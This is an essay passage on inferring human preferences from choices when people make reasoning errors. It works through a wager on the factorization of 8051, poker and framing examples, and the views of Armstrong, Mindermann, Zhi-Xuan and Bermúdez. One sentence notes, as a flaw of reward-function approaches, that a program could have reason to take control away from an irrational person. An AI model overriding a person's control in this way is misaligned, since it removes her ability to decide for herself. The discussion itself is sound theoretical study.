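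### What each added freedom costs

Every time we allow a new kind of planner or a new kind of reward function, the old explanations remain and new ones join them. The wager shows how fast this happens. Let c be the woman's credence that 8051 is composite, and let d be her dislike of wagers, in units of $100. Then:

Value of A to her = $100 × (c − d)

If she treats A as worth $50, her credence may be 0.5 with no dislike, 1 with a dislike of 0.5, or 0.7 with a dislike of 0.2. Her choices alone reveal only the difference between credence and dislike. The assumption of omniscience sets her credence, c, at 1, which gives a definite but wrong answer for her dislike.

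Now suppose she considers wagers on twenty different numbers, and the observer learns exactly what each is worth to her. How much remains open depends on the model:

- If a single search budget determines all twenty credences, the observer needs only the budget and d. Twenty values should usually be enough to estimate both.
- With a logical prior that allows any credence in any claim, there are 21 unknowns and 20 values. Raising d and every credence by the same amount changes nothing.
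- If she can also value each wager differently according to its description, there are 40 unknowns.

Suppose we add a budget of three divisions to the two budgets in the earlier example and give all six combinations equal priors. If the woman refuses the wagers on both 8051 and 8057, the probability that she just wants money is then about 16 per cent instead of under 1 per cent. That is an improvement if she might stop after three divisions, but it also makes the program less certain about a woman who does dislike wagers.

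Utility functions over whole histories allow even more explanations of the same behavior. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may prefer apples, or she may have a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to any other.

### Showing her the factors

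The observer can isolate d by fixing the woman's credence, which is one of the terms in the formula for A. Once she has seen the factors and checked the multiplication, her credence is 1, so her next choice depends only on d.

| | Plain money | Dislike of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | $100 | $20 |
| Probability of picking A | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A single choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of plain money by about 55. If d is the same for all wagers, the observer can then also work out her credences for the other nineteen from the values she put on them, but if each description has its own d, the choice resolves the ambiguity only for this wager.

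The test also provides evidence about whether she is logically omniscient. Suppose she picks B twice, sees the factors and then picks A twice. A model in which she knew the factors all along gives this sequence a probability of about 0.03 per cent, whether or not she likes wagers. A model in which she wants money and started at a credence of 0.5 gives it about 52 per cent.

This does not refute the theorem, because the reversed woman, who wants less money but picks the option she expects to be worse for her, also switches to A when she sees the factors. So does the fully rational woman whose reward function gives her 1 for B before the proof and 1 for A after it. The test works only if we assume that a proof changes what she believes and not what she wants, and that people tend to choose what they expect to be better for them. Few people would reject either assumption for a woman multiplying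 two numbers, but observing her doesn't establish either one.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, in a similar position. She has a full house, three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been betting confidently. If Alice calls, she may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

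Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside Alice's head. If she were a computer program, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. For some artificial agents, even a short program could find the part that assigns rewards, however complicated the rewards were. But this only works if we know what the parts stand for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. In practice, they say, we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, which is the same test as showing the woman the factors. They add that this test already relies on a great many normative assumptions.

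### When the test is unavailable

The observer may have no proof to show the person. A factorization is easy to check once someone has found it, but nobody can show a chess player the best move in most positions, or show a voter all the consequences of a tax.

If a proof exists but the person can't follow it, she has to take the observer's word for it. Her next choice then depends on how much she trusts the observer, which is one more unknown. Someone rating AI output that is too hard to check is in the same situation. A convincing explanation would change her rating whether or not it was correct.

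Many inferences also rely on records of past behaviour. For example, a program that learns from old medical decisions can't show the patients a second set of figures.

A proof can remove uncertainty as well as a reasoning error. Suppose the woman doesn't mind wagers but hates not knowing how one will turn out. She will refuse A before she sees the factors and take it afterwards, just like someone who only wants money. To tell the two apart, the observer could offer her a choice between $45 and a fair coin toss for $100. A fair coin toss involves nothing to work out, so if she only wants money she should take it about 62 per cent of the time, and if she hates not knowing she will nearly always refuse.

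Some disagreements can't be settled by proof. For example, no calculation can determine how much weight a patient should give to a 10 per cent risk of dying now against a better chance of being alive in five years.

### Time, approval and labelled examples

If the observer can't supply the answer, it can give the person more time to find it. A woman who wants money should start accepting each wager once she has time to reach the number's first factor, while one who dislikes wagers should refuse however long she has.

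Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generalize this idea. They propose that observers start by assuming *resource rationality*, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and give more weight to choices made after longer thought. They suggest that this "may avoid" the problem of the degenerate pairs. It seems to exclude the reversed planner, since nobody makes sensible use of her time by working out how to get less of what she wants. It also counts against the indifferent pair, because a woman with no wants would have no reason to do ten divisions. But it doesn't exclude the fully rational pair, whose planner wastes nothing and whose reward function contains all the complexity. To exclude that pair, we need a further assumption about what people can want, for example that the reward for $60 doesn't depend on whether someone has just mentioned 83.

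We might also compare what people do with what they approve of. In a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Sammy Martin points out that the two often differ. For instance, people are more impatient in their actions than in their stated preferences. If someone has the same values when she acts and when she judges, any difference between the two must be bias. This should work quite well for the walker who gives in to the doughnut shop and regrets it. It doesn't help much with the wager, because the woman who can't find the factors will approve of taking the $60 for the same reason that she takes it. Approval can also be biased, for instance by a wish to look good, and Martin accepts that someone would still have to label some examples as biases.

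Armstrong considers an observer that starts with a few such labels, for example "this is a case of anchoring, which is a bias" and "people often don't think of options they have never seen". If all goes well, the observer learns from these roughly what a preference is, and can then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. Without the labels, it has no reason to treat a psychology paper as information about preferences rather than as more human behaviour.

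In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. He argues that anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, is formally very close to a taste, and that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. The observer might then sort the labelled cases correctly but badly misclassify new ones. Making the observer more intelligent would not help, because the difficulty lies in the categories themselves.

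Language models give some support to the optimistic scenario. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that these models often use evaluative words in the right contexts, and suggest building what the models have learned into more structured models of human decisions. A model trained on human writing has presumably learned many of our shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake. But people disagree about framing, so those assumptions are less useful there than where people agree.

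The prospects for telling errors like the one about 8051 apart from values therefore seem fairly good. We need only a few uncontroversial assumptions, and they apply to many choices at once. The argument for giving up on a fixed reward function draws on harder cases.

### Doing without a fixed reward function

Christiano's case for relying on deliberation, described earlier, seems stronger given the theorem. He imagines a person who thinks for a long time and then directly scores the actions a program might take. A person's policy covers everything she would do, including what she would say after a year's thought. An observer who could predict her behaviour would therefore know her scores without having to separate her planner from her reward function. The observer would need only one normative assumption, that her final judgement is the one that counts.

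Armstrong's alternative starts from the idea that people have many partial preferences, each of which makes sense in familiar situations, and that someone has to combine them. Suppose an AI system asks a man what he really wants, and he says money and says he is sure. If the system assumes that he knows his own reward function, it will try to make him as rich as possible. If it assumes that his preferences are still incomplete, it will ask more questions, such as whether he would want the money if he couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised him.

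Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. They divide a decision into three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as whether each is kind or profitable. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and finally acts on the result. The second stage may fail, as when someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship finds neither better but doesn't find them equally good. A reward function can't represent this because it has to give each option a number.

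If that is right, an observer should want to know why the woman took the $60. She could have taken it because "I couldn't tell whether it was composite" or because "I never gamble", and the two reasons call for very different advice. The second reason also applies to lottery tickets, while a model that subtracts an amount from the value of wagers about factors might not.

These arguments make a good case against inferring a complete set of preferences from choices. They are less convincing as a way to avoid the problem of reasoning errors, which can occur at any of the three stages. If a woman evaluates A only by how much money it will bring, and wrongly calculates $50, she has made an error within a single standard. A person may even be unable to tell whether they have what they value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone who prefers road networks that allow a short tour of all the towns.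 Finding out whether a large network allows one can take an impractical amount of computation, so this person could want something definite and not know which of two maps provides it.

Another difficulty is that deliberation about values may have no fixed end point. If the woman keeps trying divisors, she will always find that 8051 is composite, whatever order she tries them in. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If the woman's conclusion after a year of thought depends on which argument she considers first, there is no single thing that she "would conclude". We could specify the order of the arguments,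 the company she keeps and how long she deliberates, but each choice would be another normative assumption.

We would also have to specify what counts as interference. A policy covers what someone would do after a good argument, and also after propaganda or brain surgery. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a program overrides a person if it puts her in a situation where she acts much worse than she could, judged by her own reward function. An approach without a reward function needs some other test. But Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that, on their approach, a program that served only an irrational person's reward function would have a reason to take control away from her, since it could satisfy that function better than she does. So even someone who thinks that wants are fixed has a reason to care about how people reach their decisions, as well as about what they want.

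### Frames that survive reflection

Suppose a patient has seen the survival and death figures for a surgery and can explain why they are equivalent, but still feels differently about the surgery depending on which figure is used. Is she making a mistake?

Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, argues that she need not be. He accepts that most people in framing experiments make one, since they tend to back down when someone points out the effect, and showing them both descriptions at once reduces it. His concern is with people who knowingly value the same outcome differently. Let F₁(o) and F₂(o) be two ways of framing an outcome o, and let A be some alternative. Someone has *quasi-cyclical* preferences if she knows that both frames describe o, and yet:

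F₁(o) ≻ A and A ≻ F₂(o)

In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter.

Bermúdez argues that we hold preferences for reasons, and that different frames bring out different reasons. Someone facing a complicated decision should be sensitive to all of these reasons, so she should consider the decision through several frames. If her preferences then conflict, the conflict comes from a process she was rationally required to follow.

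His more everyday example is self-control. In experiments by Mischel and Baker, children could have a small treat at once or a larger one if they waited. Those told to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" waited 13 minutes on average, against 5 minutes for those told to think of them as "yummy and chewy". Bermúdez suggests that adults can deliberately choose how they frame their options, and so get themselves to do what they had planned. A person may rank another drink above a clear head in the morning but below having resisted temptation, although she knows that the clear head and having resisted are the same outcome.

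Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, replies that Agamemnon's two preferences hold only other things being equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can consistently choose tea over an expensive, watery coffee. Similarly, Agamemnon would normally rather fail his ships than kill his daughter, but here other things are not equal, and he has to judge the whole outcome once. If the drinker values resisting temptation, then that was always part of the value of a clear head, so on Lau's account she did make an error of calculation when she first left it out. *Frames, Trade-offs, and Perspectives* (2022) similarly objects that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes, and that people make ordinary trade-offs between those aspects. *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects*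 (2022) also denies that quasi-cyclical preferences are the best description of Agamemnon, and offers two others. Which of the two is better depends on whether a preference ordering represents what is better by his own standards or what he is disposed to do.

The replies seem right about Agamemnon. He acts only once, and an observer would see him hesitate and then choose. Nothing he does shows a preference for o under one name and against it under another.

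But the replies don't entirely rule out quasi-cyclical preferences, which a series of trades could reveal. Suppose the patient has an appointment for "surgery, which ten in a hundred don't survive". She pays $10 to change it to radiation, then another $10 to change that to "surgery, which ninety in a hundred survive". She is now $20 poorer and has the appointment she started with. Most people would presumably ask for their money back, which would suggest that they had felt drawn to both treatments and not yet decided between them. If she understood all this and was content to have paid, no reward function over medical outcomes and money would fit her choices.

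Lau also suggests accommodating such a person by treating the frame as part of what she chooses. This is plausible when the frame has effects of its own. Someone who starts a difficult course believing that ability can grow may do better in it, so starting with and without that belief are different options in the ordinary sense. If the frame has no effects, treating it as part of the choice can make the principle impossible to refute, because an observer can explain every reversal by counting the two descriptions as two outcomes. The problem of 40 unknowns would then return.

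Whether or not the patient who pays twice is rational, she is not failing to draw a conclusion. A program that tried to correct her choice as it would correct the choice about 8051 would have no new fact to show her. It would do better to tell her what the two changes cost her and let her decide.

### Observations that would favour each position

An experimenter could test the positions on one group of people. Each person would choose between the same options under two descriptions, several weeks apart. Later, she would choose again after being given more time to think, a reminder of relevant facts she already knows, or a statement that the two descriptions are equivalent. The experimenter would have to assume that none of this help changes what people want.

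| Observation | Position it would favour |
|---|---|
| After a reminder, people draw distant conclusions from the facts as readily as close ones | Keeping logical omniscience within each fragment of belief |
| People get more answers right as they have more time, in the order of how much searching each one takes | Modelling limited computation |
| More time changes little, but choices under the two descriptions agree once people learn that they are equivalent | Letting belief distinguish equivalent claims |
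| People can explain the equivalence, know what their choices cost them and keep making them | Letting preference distinguish equivalent options |
| People with the same information settle on different answers depending on the order of the questions, and on reflection disown neither | Inferring no fixed reward function |

The last two rows are the easiest to confuse, since in both cases no further fact would change the person's mind. The experimenter could separate them by asking the questions again in a different order. Someone who values the descriptions themselves should give the same pair of answers, while someone who constructs her preferences as she goes may well give a different pair.
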